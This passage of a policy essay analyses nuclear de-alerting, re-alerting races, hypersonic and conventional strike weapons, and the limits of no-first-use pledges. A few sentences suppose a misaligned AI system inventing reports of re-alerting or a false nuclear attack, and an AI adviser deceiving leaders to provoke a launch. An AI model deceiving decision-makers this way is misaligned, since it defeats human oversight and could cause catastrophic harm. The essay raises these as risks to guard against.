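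Ford is right that de-alerting would bring one decision forward. But re-alerting too early is a much less serious mistake than launching too early, because crews can take a missile off alert again. The danger in re-alerting is how the rival responds to it.

Ford proposes keeping the option of launching on warning while giving leaders less reason to use it. He would make command systems more likely to survive an attack, so that a president could wait and still retaliate, and would build missile defences to protect against an accidental launch or a false alarm about a small attack. Better command systems have wide support, including from Chambers and colleagues and from Blair. Missile defences are harder to reconcile with Ford's aim of avoiding trade-offs between deterrence and safety. Karas warned that Russia might respond to a threatening American defence by keeping its SS-18s on alert for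 as long as possible.

Brown and Lewis would also leave some weapons on alert but change the president's instructions to the military. Planners would have to assume that the president might withhold nuclear forces for days before retaliating, and crews would practise for that delay. This would help counter the pressure that rehearsed procedures put on a president to launch quickly.

Under either proposal, the missiles could still fire within minutes, so neither offers the protection of a physical delay if someone deceives the president.

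### Whether faked re-alerting could start a race

A false report that a rival is putting its nuclear weapons back on alert could lead a state to do the same, because re-alerting looks like a sensible precaution even to leaders who do not believe an attack has begun. An AI system that combines satellite images with other intelligence could produce such a report by mistake, an adversary could deceive the system with false data, or a misaligned system could invent the report.

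Suppose a leader initially thinks there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the rival is re-alerting. Under Bayes' rule, if the threshold is 1.1 per cent, the leader should re-alert if the report is a little over twice as likely to appear when the rival is re-alerting as when it is not. If the threshold is 33 per cent, the report would have to be about 100 times as likely. Surviving forces therefore give some protection against this kind of deception even if nobody improves the intelligence system.

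Even a brief deception could start a race to re-alert. Once the deceived government began sending crews to its silos, its rival would see them and might re-alert too. The first government would then have real evidence for what it had wrongly believed. The race could continue after analysts found the mistake, unless the two governments were talking and willing to reverse their preparations together.

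A race to re-alert would still stop short of a launch. If both countries finished re-alerting, they would be in roughly the same position as in a crisis today, with missiles ready and tempers high. The added danger comes while one country is ahead and might be tempted to strike. A deceiver who wanted a war would also have to produce a convincing attack warning later, after people had had time to investigate the first report.

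Visible forms of de-alerting would make that investigation easier. If an AI system reported that crews were reinstalling warheads across Russia, inspectors or independent sensors at a sample of silos could show that nothing had moved. Podvig's plan to keep all re-alerting secret would rule out this check, though it would also give a deceiver fewer public signs to fake.

### Slower and staged re-alerting

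Karas compared slow re-alerting to two gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeep. They can still fetch the guns and fight outside, but they have time to reconsider on the way. He also warned that if nuclear war seemed further off, leaders might think a conventional clash was safer, or one side might seize territory quickly before nuclear threats could have much effect.

A longer re-alerting delay gives both governments more time to check a false report, but a government that starts re-alerting late may stay behind for longer, so the delay does not always make waiting safer. It helps most when both countries need about the same time to re-alert and can see each other begin.

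Re-alerting in stages could help, depending on what the warheads armed in the first stage could destroy. Suppose the two governments agreed to re-alert a tenth of their forces at a time, pausing for talks after each step. If every payoff in the game also shrank to a tenth, the threshold would still be 1.1 per cent. But 50 newly armed warheads could not destroy a dispersed reserve of 500, so the loss from falling one stage behind might be 1.2 instead of 10, which would raise the threshold to 33 per cent. If the reserve were in a few depots, 50 warheads might be enough to destroy it, and the first stage would be the most dangerous.

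The order of the stages matters too. Karas points out that some alert measures, such as sending submarines to sea or moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons, protect weapons without any need to fire them early. If re-alerting began with these steps and left reinstalling warheads until last, a government deceived by a false report would first make its own forces safer from attack, and would then have less to lose by waiting before the next stage. Its rival might still mistake departing submarines for preparations to attack, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand on what the first stage would look like.

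## Hypersonic and conventional weapons that shorten decision time

De-alerting lengthens the time a country needs to launch its own missiles, however soon an enemy's missiles could arrive. If crews need two and a half hours to reset the safety switches in their silos, those missiles will stay in the ground whether the reported attack is 30 minutes away or ten. Faster weapons therefore leave this protection against a mistaken launch intact, but they make governments less willing to accept de-alerting, because a country that expects little warning has more reason to keep its missiles ready.

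American planners reasoned this way in the 1960s. The National Security Archive (2019) published part of a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that suggested launching on warning was the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles, which might arrive before the silo missiles could escape. A 1975 RAND study in the same collection estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Altitude matters because nearby nuclear explosions could destroy a missile that has just taken off.

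### Warning times compared

Flight time is only the upper limit on warning. A slow weapon that evades detection can give less warning than a fast one that satellites detect at launch.

| Weapon | Flight time | When defenders would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes | Satellites at launch, radar well before impact |
| Submarine ballistic missile fired from near the coast | 15 minutes or less | Satellites at launch, radar soon after |
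| Intermediate-range ballistic missile, 2,000 to 3,000 km | About 12 to 15 minutes | Satellites at launch, radar soon after |
| Hypersonic glider over intercontinental distance | Slightly under 30 minutes | Satellites at launch, radar only in the last few minutes |
| Stealthy subsonic cruise missile, 1,000 km | Over an hour | Perhaps shortly before impact, perhaps never |

Submarine missiles can arrive even sooner on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and shorter than the usual arc. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and former Soviet missiles could hit bomber bases this way from about 2,000 km, in roughly the time it takes to launch a land-based missile. Destroying hardened targets such as silos would have required a new manoeuvring warhead, so the danger was mainly to bombers and command posts. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories*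 (1982) had judged that Soviet submarines were unlikely to use their missiles in this way. Gronlund and Wright thought a ban on flight-testing such trajectories could contain the threat.

Intermediate-range missiles are the main concern in Europe. In 2024 the United States and Germany announced plans to station three conventional missile systems in Germany, including Dark Eagle, a hypersonic weapon with a reported range of 2,775 km and a top speed of Mach 17, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). President Putin responded that such missiles could reach targets in Russia in "about 10 minutes", the Shepparton News reported. This is plausible for Dark Eagle, which would have to average only about half its top speed to cover the roughly 1,600 km from Berlin to Moscow in that time. The Tomahawk cruise missiles in the same package would need nearly two hours to cover that distance.

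Washington cancelled the deployment in 2026. By then Russia had dropped its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, citing the American plans. Defence Matters notes that Moscow had credited Dark Eagle with a range of 5,500 km, about twice the usual estimate. Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine for the second time in January 2026. Missile Matters' *The Oreshnik Problem for Europe* estimates its maximum range at 3,000 to 5,500 km, enough to reach most European capitals.

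The shortest decision window described in a recent crisis involved supersonic cruise missiles rather than ballistic missiles or gliders. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) says this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But no leader can make a considered decision in 45 seconds, however good the software. In practice, Pakistan rode out the strike and did not respond with nuclear weapons.

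### Whether gliders arrive sooner

A hypersonic glider launches on a rocket, like a ballistic warhead, but then re-enters the upper atmosphere and glides to its target, and it can steer on the way. Both supporters and critics of these weapons have said they drastically cut the time available to respond.

The modelling does not support that for intercontinental distances. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, compared a glider with ballistic missiles launched on the same rocket. The modelled glider, based on the experimental American HTV-2, began its glide 10 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km per second. A glider that starts at 6 km per second loses half its speed to drag over the next 6,000 km, while a ballistic warhead spends most of its flight in space, where there is almost no drag.

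The glider arrived a little sooner than a missile on the standard ballistic arc, which rises more than 1,000 km above the Earth, because the glider's path is shorter. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory arrived before both, and its lead over the glider grew with distance. The Congressional Research Service agrees that gliders are no faster than ballistic warheads and that their ability to manoeuvre sets them apart.

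Detection is more open to dispute. Officials have said that existing American sensors cannot adequately detect and track hypersonic weapons. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler, 2024) quotes Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, as saying that they are "10 to 20 times dimmer" than the objects American satellites normally track. Tracy and Wright calculated how much infrared light a hot glider would emit and compared it with published estimates of what the satellites can detect. They found that the older American warning satellites could follow the glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three-quarters of its maximum range, and that a newer type could follow it almost all the way. After fading from view, the glider could turn aside by only about 200 km.

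Both claims can be true, because a glider could be much dimmer than a rocket plume and still be bright enough to detect. The performance of the newer satellites is secret, so Tracy and Wright had to use a hypothetical sensor with similar features. Griffin had access to better data, but he was also making the case for new sensors. Nobody disputes that satellites would detect the rocket launch. Tracking the glider continuously is harder, but it matters more for shooting the glider down than for knowing that an attack has begun.

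Gliders affect a launch decision mainly by delaying detection by ground radar. They shorten the time left after radar confirms an attack much more than they shorten the flight. Radar can detect a warhead high in space from thousands of kilometres away, but the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres. A glider that had slowed to 3 km per second would cover the last 500 km in under three minutes. Under dual phenomenology, radar is supposed to confirm what the satellites report. A president who waited for that confirmation would have no time to launch before impact, so launching in time would mean relying on a single kind of sensor.

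The small number of hypersonic gliders limits the danger for now. Russia announced in 2019 that it had activated two missiles carrying its Avangard glider, and each reportedly carries one glider in place of up to six ordinary warheads. A handful of gliders could not destroy 400 silos, but they could hit command posts, and Chambers and colleagues regard an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time. China has also tested a glider released from orbit. According to the Congressional Research Service, such a weapon could approach over the South Pole and avoid American warning sensors that watch the northern routes.

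### Non-nuclear strikes on nuclear forces

Conventional counterforce means attacking an opponent's missiles, bombers, radars and command posts without nuclear weapons, and it has become more practical as missiles have become more accurate. The United States wants conventionally armed gliders, partly to strike targets that may soon move or fire, such as road-mobile missiles, an example Sayler gives. It is not known to be developing nuclear-armed gliders. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* puts the conventional gliders' flight time at roughly 15 to 30 minutes over thousands of kilometres. It found that ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads could do much the same job for less.

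Chambers and colleagues suggest that ready non-nuclear strike options could, in a few circumstances, relieve the pressure on a president to use a nuclear weapon quickly. But these options may also make an adversary feel threatened. Some analysts believe China built nuclear-armed gliders partly because it feared that American conventional weapons would destroy much of its arsenal and that missile defences would stop the rest. The cancelled deployment in Germany would have raised similar fears in Russia. Matlé and Rácz (2026), in *Russia’s Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*, regret the cancellation because the deployment would have threatened strategic air bases and command centres.

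A leader might also be quicker to order a conventional strike on nuclear forces than a nuclear one, because the conventional strike seems less likely to start a nuclear war. Several governments have tried to discourage that belief. Su and colleagues cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which kept open the option of a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and a 2022 North Korean law that allows pre-emptive nuclear use even against a country without nuclear weapons.

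De-alerted forces would be exposed to such strikes for longer, because an attacker could also hit the equipment crews need to re-alert them. A government that feared this would want to start re-alerting earlier in a crisis, while its crews could still work undisturbed.

### Ukrainian attacks on radars and bombers

In the war in Ukraine, a country without nuclear weapons has for the first time damaged a nuclear power's strategic forces. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a long-range warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later, Ukraine attacked another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Both radars are part of the network Russia would use to confirm a nuclear attack.

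On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at several bases, one of them in Siberia, using drones launched from trucks it had secretly brought into Russia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about half of those destroyed. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine used AI to help the drones navigate and recognise targets, and cite a *Kyiv Post* account of Ukraine training the software at an aviation museum.

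Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine had allowed it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked facilities vital to its nuclear response. The two attacks arguably met that condition, yet Russia answered the raid on its bombers with heavy conventional strikes on Ukrainian cities. In November 2024, between the two attacks, Russia revised the doctrine to cover aggression by a non-nuclear country backed by a nuclear-armed one. Ukraine closely fits that description, although Russia had other reasons for the change, such as Western missile deliveries.

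Russia has since used nuclear exercises as a warning. Hundreds of Ukrainian drones attacked Moscow on 17 May 2026. Two days later, Russia began an exercise in which 64,000 soldiers and eight missile submarines rehearsed a nuclear response to attacks, including conventional ones. Matlé and Rácz thought from the outset that Russia was unlikely to use the exercise as cover for nuclear escalation, noting that it had not pulled its troops back from the front. Russia had publicised a missile test in a similar way earlier that month, but they point out that preparations for it were visible in March. The timing of these displays is therefore weaker evidence of a direct response than it appears.

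Russia's restraint is reassuring, but it does not show that attacks on warning systems are safe. Russia knew who was attacking, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If a radar failed during a confrontation with the United States, Russian officers would have to consider whether someone had disabled it to hide a nuclear strike, and they would have one fewer sensor to check with.

The attack on the bombers complicates the best precedent for de-alerting, the bomber stand-down of the early 1990s, because a parked bomber is easy to destroy. But keeping the bombers on alert would probably not have saved them, because the drones were launched nearby with almost no warning. Shelters and dispersal protect aircraft from such attacks without making anyone readier to launch a nuclear strike.

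### Warning satellites that also serve in conventional wars

American warning satellites were built to detect Soviet intercontinental missiles, but during the 1991 Gulf War they also routinely detected launches of Iraqi Scuds, which are smaller. The Mitchell Institute (2022) explains that the next generation, the Space-Based Infrared System, made detecting shorter-range missiles a regular function. In a war over Taiwan, for example, these satellites could warn American bases of Chinese conventional missiles.

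That gives China a military reason to disable the satellites even if it has no intention of using nuclear weapons. The United States could not easily tell whether China had done so to protect its conventional missiles or to conceal a nuclear attack. Specialists call this problem entanglement, and it also applies to computer networks. Su and colleagues describe discussions in which Chinese and American experts worried about cyberattacks on systems with both nuclear and conventional uses, and about third parties who might carry out such attacks to provoke a conflict.

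Separate satellites for nuclear warning would reduce the problem, but they would cost more, and an opponent would have to believe that they had no conventional use. New satellites designed to track gliders will make the problem worse if they also guide missile defences, because an attacker will want to destroy them early.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines with AI

Mobile missiles and submarines let a country wait before launching because an enemy cannot find them. China and Russia rely most on mobile missiles, and the United States on submarines. AI might make both easier to find by searching satellite images, sonar recordings and other data much faster than human analysts can. In 2018 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly feared technology for tracking mobile launchers, which would threaten their ability to retaliate "once it reaches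 maturity". A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore argued that advances in anti-submarine warfare, helped by AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous systems, might expose American submarines, and proposed mobile land-based missiles as a backup.

The 2025 attack on Russia's bombers is the strongest recent evidence that AI can help find nuclear forces, but those aircraft were large, stationary and parked in the open at known bases. Recognising one from a drone overhead is far easier than finding a mobile launcher under trees or a submarine in deep water. After finding a mobile launcher, an attacker would also have to keep track of it and redirect the weapon in flight, because a launcher moving at 40 km an hour could travel 10 to 20 km in the 15 to 30 minutes that a hypersonic weapon takes to arrive.

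Submarines are an even harder problem for an attacker, because it has to find nearly all of them. If it had a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independent of the others, it would find all eight American submarines at sea only 43 per cent of the time. It would find all four of Russia's 66 per cent of the time, and Britain's one 90 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding all eight American submarines, it would need an almost 99 per cent chance of finding each. A single missed American submarine would have about 90 warheads.

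Assuming that submarines would be detected independently of one another makes larger fleets look safer than they are, because a new sensor that made one submarine visible would probably make its sister ships visible too. No government has publicly demonstrated such a sensor, though a country that had one would have good reason to hide it. The public evidence up to late 2026 therefore supports concern about mobile launchers and exposed aircraft more than it supports predictions that submarines will soon be easy to detect. Governments may still act on those predictions, since new submarines take decades to build and remain in service for decades more.

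### From faster threats to more believable false alarms

All these developments reduce how certain a leader must be that an attack is real to justify launching on a warning. In the earlier example, where a mistaken war was 100 times as bad as losing the vulnerable missiles, the threshold was about 99 per cent. If new weapons threatened so much of the force that the loss from waiting became ten times greater, the threshold would fall to about 91 per cent. The leader would also have less time to reach it.

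Some countries are moving in the predicted direction. China is building the means to launch on warning, and a retired officer of its missile force said in 2020 that it could react within a few minutes. Some analysts think India is preparing for the same option, partly by keeping missiles in sealed canisters that let crews attach warheads in advance. Neither example proves that fast or accurate conventional weapons were the cause. Su and colleagues list other possible responses to a threatened arsenal, including building more silos and mobile missiles, which can protect it without requiring a quick decision.

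Higher alert is also a poor answer to the fastest attacks. American detection, assessment, briefing and launch take 12 or 13 minutes even if the president decides instantly. If a missile will hit the capital in ten minutes, no level of readiness allows the president to launch by that procedure before it hits. A government can either prepare to retaliate after the attack or remove steps from the procedure, perhaps by giving officers advance authority or letting software make the assessment. Removing steps would leave fewer people able to notice an error.

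These weapons make false reports of an attack more believable. In the 1970s, a warning that missiles would hit Washington in a few minutes, with no radar confirmation, would have had few innocent explanations but also few plausible attackers. Today an AI system could offer a technically sound explanation for the missing radar track, such as a low-flying glider. The lack of confirming evidence, which usually exposes a false alarm, would then be consistent with a real attack. If drones or hackers had already damaged a radar that week, officers would have another reason to accept the missing track.

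## What a no-first-use pledge does and does not forbid

A no-first-use pledge permits nuclear use only "in response to an adversary's nuclear attack", as Chambers, Milne and colleagues write in *No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the US Congress. The pledge therefore depends on a leader knowing whether a nuclear attack has begun, and false alarms that are hard to disprove weaken it. According to the encyclopedia article *No first use*, China made this pledge in 1964 and India in 1998, and no other nuclear power formally maintains one.

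A no-first-use pledge is easy to confuse with several other commitments. Under a "sole purpose" policy, a government holds nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, answer it, and people disagree about whether this also forbids first use. A government that promises not to launch on warning would retaliate only after a nuclear weapon had exploded. De-alerting usually changes the hardware so that crews must ready the missiles before they can launch them. A government could pledge no-first-use and keep every missile ready to fire within a minute, or it could take its missiles off alert and still reserve the right to strike first.

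| Commitment | First strike in a conventional war | Launch on a warning the leader believes | Can the leader set it aside at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-first-use | Forbidden | Allowed, unless "attack" means an explosion | Yes |
| Sole purpose | Disputed | Allowed | Yes |
| No launch on warning | Allowed | Forbidden | Yes |
| De-alerting | Possible after re-alerting | Impossible until crews re-alert | No |

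Even specialists use some of these terms inconsistently. In *Eliminate Launch on Warning*, Phillips and Starr found that Russian experts use "launch under attack" for retaliation after confirmed explosions, while the Pentagon's dictionary used it for launching before the explosions. A retired British officer told them that "launch on warning" could mean striking on good intelligence before the enemy had fired anything. A government that wanted a rival to understand its no-first-use pledge would have to define what counts as an attack.

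### How a false warning gets past the pledge

Suppose a country has sincerely pledged no-first-use, and its warning system wrongly reports that 200 nuclear missiles are on their way. The pledge allows the country to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and the leader has to rely on reports from officers and machines to judge whether one is happening. He believes the report and orders what he thinks is retaliation. Officers who would have refused to strike first carry out the order because they believe the report too. The missiles hit a country that has fired nothing, so the leader's country has used nuclear weapons first even though he believes he kept the pledge.

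Everyone in this sequence acts in good faith, so a more sincere pledge would not have helped. Training an AI adviser never to recommend first use would not help either, because an adviser that accepted the same false data would also classify the launch as retaliation. A misaligned system with the goal of starting a war would only have to report a false attack, without arguing against the pledge.

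A no-first-use pledge closes this gap if it defines "attack" as a nuclear explosion rather than a launch reported by sensors. China's pledge, the oldest and most emphatic in force, does not specify which definition applies.

### China's pledge and early-warning counterstrike

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), a government white paper, repeats China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". A defence ministry spokesperson restated the policy in June 2026 (China Military Online, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*, 2026). The white paper also commits China to "striking only after being attacked" but does not define when an attack begins. The chapter containing the pledge lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China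 is improving.

Chinese authorities have given opposite answers on whether launch on warning, which Chinese military writers call "early warning counterstrike", would break China's no-first-use pledge. A 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science, quoted in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), held that it would not. The textbook would allow a launch before enemy warheads exploded, after "truly ascertaining that the enemy has already launched nuclear missiles against us". Fu Cong, who then headed the foreign ministry's arms control department, disagreed in 2019. *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack* (Kulacki, 2019) reports that he considered launch on warning incompatible with the pledge and asked all nuclear-armed states to abandon the practice.

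Neither answer shows what China's leaders would do, because the academy's textbooks do not necessarily reflect the leadership's views and Fu presented his answer as his own view. The 2020 edition of the textbook dropped the passage but still called for missiles on relatively high alert. Fu's reading is safer, because the textbook's depends entirely on "truly ascertaining" an attack, and officers fooled by a good deception would believe they had done so.

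China has meanwhile built much of what it would need to launch on warning. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably made progress toward early warning counterstrike in 2024. It launched two more satellites that probably carry infrared sensors, and its large radars could corroborate their alerts. In December 2024 its forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a launch on warning would require. The Pentagon also thinks China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, about a third of the total (Liang, 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*).

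A silo loaded with a missile does not necessarily hold a warhead, since China probably still stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think President Xi Jinping's purge of Rocket Force commanders makes him unlikely to hand warheads over to the force in normal times. But they can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate that China has more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has the sensors, alert forces and command arrangements for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted one yet.

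The scholar Tong Zhao, whom Cheng cites, writes that China's Rocket Force launch drills assume an enemy nuclear strike has already happened, and that crews practise working amid radioactive contamination. Those drills prepare crews to ride out an attack, but the rapid launches of December 2024 look more like practice for firing before impact.

In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) finds from Chinese sources that China is applying its old strategy to a new main adversary. China could keep that strategy and still move toward launch on warning, because it could still intend only to retaliate, but much sooner. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security notes that prompt launch would be a major departure from storing warheads separately from missiles, which would have delayed any retaliation by hours or possibly days. That delay has done more than the wording of the pledge to protect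 other countries from a mistaken Chinese launch.

AI could make such a mistake more likely. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) think that China probably has no firm dual-phenomenology rule, although they say outsiders can't be highly confident of this. Some Chinese researchers hope that AI and fused sensor data will filter out false alarms without slowing the response. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missing a real attack. A detector set to miss as few attacks as possible usually produces more false alarms.

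The white paper's safety assurances cover unauthorized and accidental launches, but not a launch ordered by mistake. The paper promises that units will strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. A mistaken launch would begin with a valid order from that commission, so strict obedience would help carry it out.

### India's wider exceptions

*No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* (Mount, 2024) notes "significant qualifications" in India's pledge. The best known is that India's doctrine allows a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. A false report of such an attack could therefore lead to nuclear use that the policy permits, even if no one faked a missile launch.

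Biological attacks are especially hard to tell from natural outbreaks, and investigators might need weeks to decide whether an outbreak was deliberate and who caused it. India's leaders would be under less time pressure than in a missile alarm, but they would depend heavily on laboratory analysis and intelligence, which an AI system could get wrong or an adversary could corrupt. If a pledge's exceptions are narrower, fewer kinds of false report can trigger them.

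The public evidence that India is preparing to launch on warning is weaker than the evidence for China. Analysts have mainly inferred it from India's storage of missiles in sealed canisters. If India did adopt the practice, its pledge would have the same gap as China's, and it would have much less time to notice a mistake because missiles from neighbouring Pakistan would arrive sooner.

### A promise to wait for an explosion

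Phillips and Starr propose a pledge called "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation" that would close the gap. A government would keep its missiles on alert and could retaliate within moments of the first nuclear explosion, but not before. If the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion, everyone would know the alarm was false and crews would stand down.

They argue that one country could adopt this policy immediately, without a treaty, inspectors or a matching step by its rival. The risk of war from a false warning would fall by about half if either Russia or the United States did so, and to zero if both did. The policy needs no verification because it prevents the country's own mistakes, which is the same reason Podvig gave for secret de-alerting.

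Phillips and Starr even consider verification undesirable. A government planning a disarming first strike would want to be certain that its victim would wait before retaliating, and an unverified promise leaves it unsure. They also think an attacker would gain little from certainty, because each side then had over 2,000 warheads ready to launch, and they estimated that 5 per cent would be enough to destroy the attacking country. No attacker could count on disabling the other 95 per cent within half a minute of the first explosion.

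Phillips and Starr oversimplify how far the risk would fall. It would halve only if both countries were equally prone to false alarms, yet they themselves describe gaps and decay in the Russian warning system. It would fall to zero only if leaders kept the promise and nobody mistook something else for a nuclear explosion.

A no-first-use pledge would leave the missiles ready to launch, so a leader could break it in the emergency it was made for. Phillips and Starr offer it only as a stopgap until governments manage to de-alert. Deleting prompt-launch options from the war plans, as Blair proposed, would make the pledge harder to break.

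Their method of guaranteeing retaliation also creates a new target for deception. While the reported missiles were in flight, silo crews would complete every launch step except the last. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions would be linked directly to the silos, and their first signal would trigger a launch authorised in advance. During a false alarm, a forged signal or a single accidental explosion could then start the war the policy was meant to prevent. The United States could avoid this by requiring a new order after the explosion, since hundreds of its warheads would survive at sea.

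An explosion also does not show who caused it. If terrorists set off a bomb and an AI system wrongly traced it to Russia, an American president could honour both no-first-use and the promise to wait, and still attack a country that had done nothing. Attribution can take days or longer, so to avoid this mistake a government would have to hold back well after the first explosion.

A promise not to launch on warning still permits a deliberate first strike, so it does not replace a no-first-use pledge. A state that makes both promises commits not to launch nuclear weapons until an enemy nuclear weapon has exploded. China's pledge already includes that commitment, according to Fu Cong's interpretation.

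### First strikes that no-first-use would block

A no-first-use pledge protects more against corrupted advice than against corrupted warnings. In a conventional war, an AI adviser to the losing side might predict that a single nuclear strike on the enemy's fleet would end the fighting, or that the enemy will use nuclear weapons tomorrow. It might report that conventional raids are about to destroy the country's remaining missiles, or that the rival's hackers have broken into its command network. Any of this could be false because of error, tampering or deception by the adviser. The pledge rules out a nuclear response in every case, even if the advice is true, because no nuclear attack has taken place.

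A leader who keeps a no-first-use pledge will not launch nuclear weapons because an adviser predicts that the enemy will strike soon. This matters because waiting often cannot disprove such a prediction, since each quiet day is consistent with an attack the next day. Anyone trying to provoke a launch must instead fake an attack in progress. That is harder to do, and waiting will expose it. A false report that missiles will land at 10:40, for example, is disproved by 10:41. A leader who had also promised not to launch on warning would wait to see whether the missiles landed.

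The protection lasts only as long as the leader's commitment to the pledge. Cheng thinks that China still follows no-first-use but that its leaders might consider abandoning it under an existential threat. She cites a 2004 Chinese military text that lists situations for "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", including conventional attacks on nuclear sites or major cities and threats to the regime. The text recommends nuclear threats in these cases but also reaffirms the pledge. Kulacki suspects the text was a bluff to deter conventional attack.

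A deceiver could therefore try to persuade Chinese leaders that the regime was about to fall. This would be harder than persuading a government without a pledge to launch a nuclear strike. The deceiver would have to convince Chinese leaders both that the danger was real and that it justified breaking a promise China has kept since 1964. Military planners who take the pledge seriously would also have fewer first-strike options ready to offer.

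### How a pledge changes the odds that a warning is true

A pledge can also help a country judge a warning of attack, if that country believes its rival's promise. Before any alarm, there are some odds that an attack would begin at that moment, and believing the pledge lowers them. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying those odds by the strength of the warning gives the odds that the attack is real. The strength of the warning is how many times likelier the same evidence would be in a real attack than without one.

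Suppose that in a crisis the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000, and that a warning is 100,000 times more likely if an attack is under way than if it is not. After the warning, the odds that the attack is real are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. If a believed no-first-use pledge had made an attack ten times less likely beforehand, the prior odds would be 1 to 100,000, and the same warning would leave a probability of 50 per cent.

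These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack during a crisis. But the difference could decide whether a leader launches. If a mistaken war would be ten times as bad as the losses from waiting, the threshold for launching is 10 to 1 odds that the attack is real. Without the pledge, the leader is exactly at that threshold, but with it he would need a warning ten times as strong to reach it.

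The warning in the example favours attack by 100,000 to 1, which makes it extraordinarily strong evidence. Such a warning could arise without an attack only once in every 100,000 comparable moments. Phillips and Starr cite a count of 20,784 false indications of attack in the United States between 1977 and 1984, of which more than 1,000 needed a second look.

The possibility of deception also limits how strong any warning can be. If there is one chance in 1,000 that someone would fake a complete and convincing attack at that moment, the evidence cannot favour a real attack by more than 1,000 to 1, however perfect it looks. The probability of a real attack would then be about 9 per cent in the crisis without a pledge and about 1 per cent with the pledge. A leader who knows that AI makes fakes easier should trust a flawless warning less. False intelligence before the alarm could cancel the benefit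 of the pledge by raising the prior odds tenfold.

### Whose pledge does the work

In this calculation, only the suspected attacker's pledge helps. A Chinese pledge gives American officers a reason to doubt a report of Chinese missiles, but it doesn't help Chinese officers judge whether a report of American missiles is true. An American pledge would help them do that if they believed it.

A country that adopts no-first-use therefore protects itself mainly against its rival's false alarms. The pledge also helps indirectly with its own false alarms, because a rival that no longer fears a first strike has less reason to launch one, which makes a warning of its attack less plausible. Both countries must pledge to get the full benefit. China proposed a mutual no-first-use treaty to the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT in 1994 and again in 2024. Its only mutual declaration is with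 Russia, made in 1994, although Russia had dropped the Soviet Union's general pledge the year before.

### Whether a rival would believe it

Nobody can inspect a government's intentions, and a rival is least likely to trust them in a crisis. The standard cautionary example is the Soviet pledge of 1982. Soviet military leaders secretly kept their existing doctrine, according to Gural in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition*. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) compared how adversaries saw the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges. They argue that an adversary believes a pledge only if relations are fairly good or the country making it has virtually no ability to strike first.

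That is a serious problem for the calculation above, because partly believing a pledge helps surprisingly little. The table assumes that a pledge the rival is certain to keep makes an attack ten times less likely, and that a pledge it will ignore has no effect.

| Leader's confidence that the rival's pledge will hold | Prior odds of attack | Odds after the warning | Probability of a real attack |
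|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 50% | About 1 to 18,000 | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| 90% | About 1 to 53,000 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| Complete | 1 to 100,000 | Even | 50% |

A leader who is 90 per cent confident in the pledge still concludes that an attack is nearly twice as likely as not, because most of the risk comes from the 10 per cent chance that the pledge is worthless.

*It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* argues that an unenforceable pledge may still mean something if a government designs its forces around it. Those forces would need to be capable of assured retaliation but unable to destroy an adversary's arsenal before launch. Verification then matters, because the rival has to see those forces to be reassured by them. No-first-use affects a rival's judgement only if the rival believes it, whereas a promise not to launch on warning can protect a country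 even if it is kept secret.

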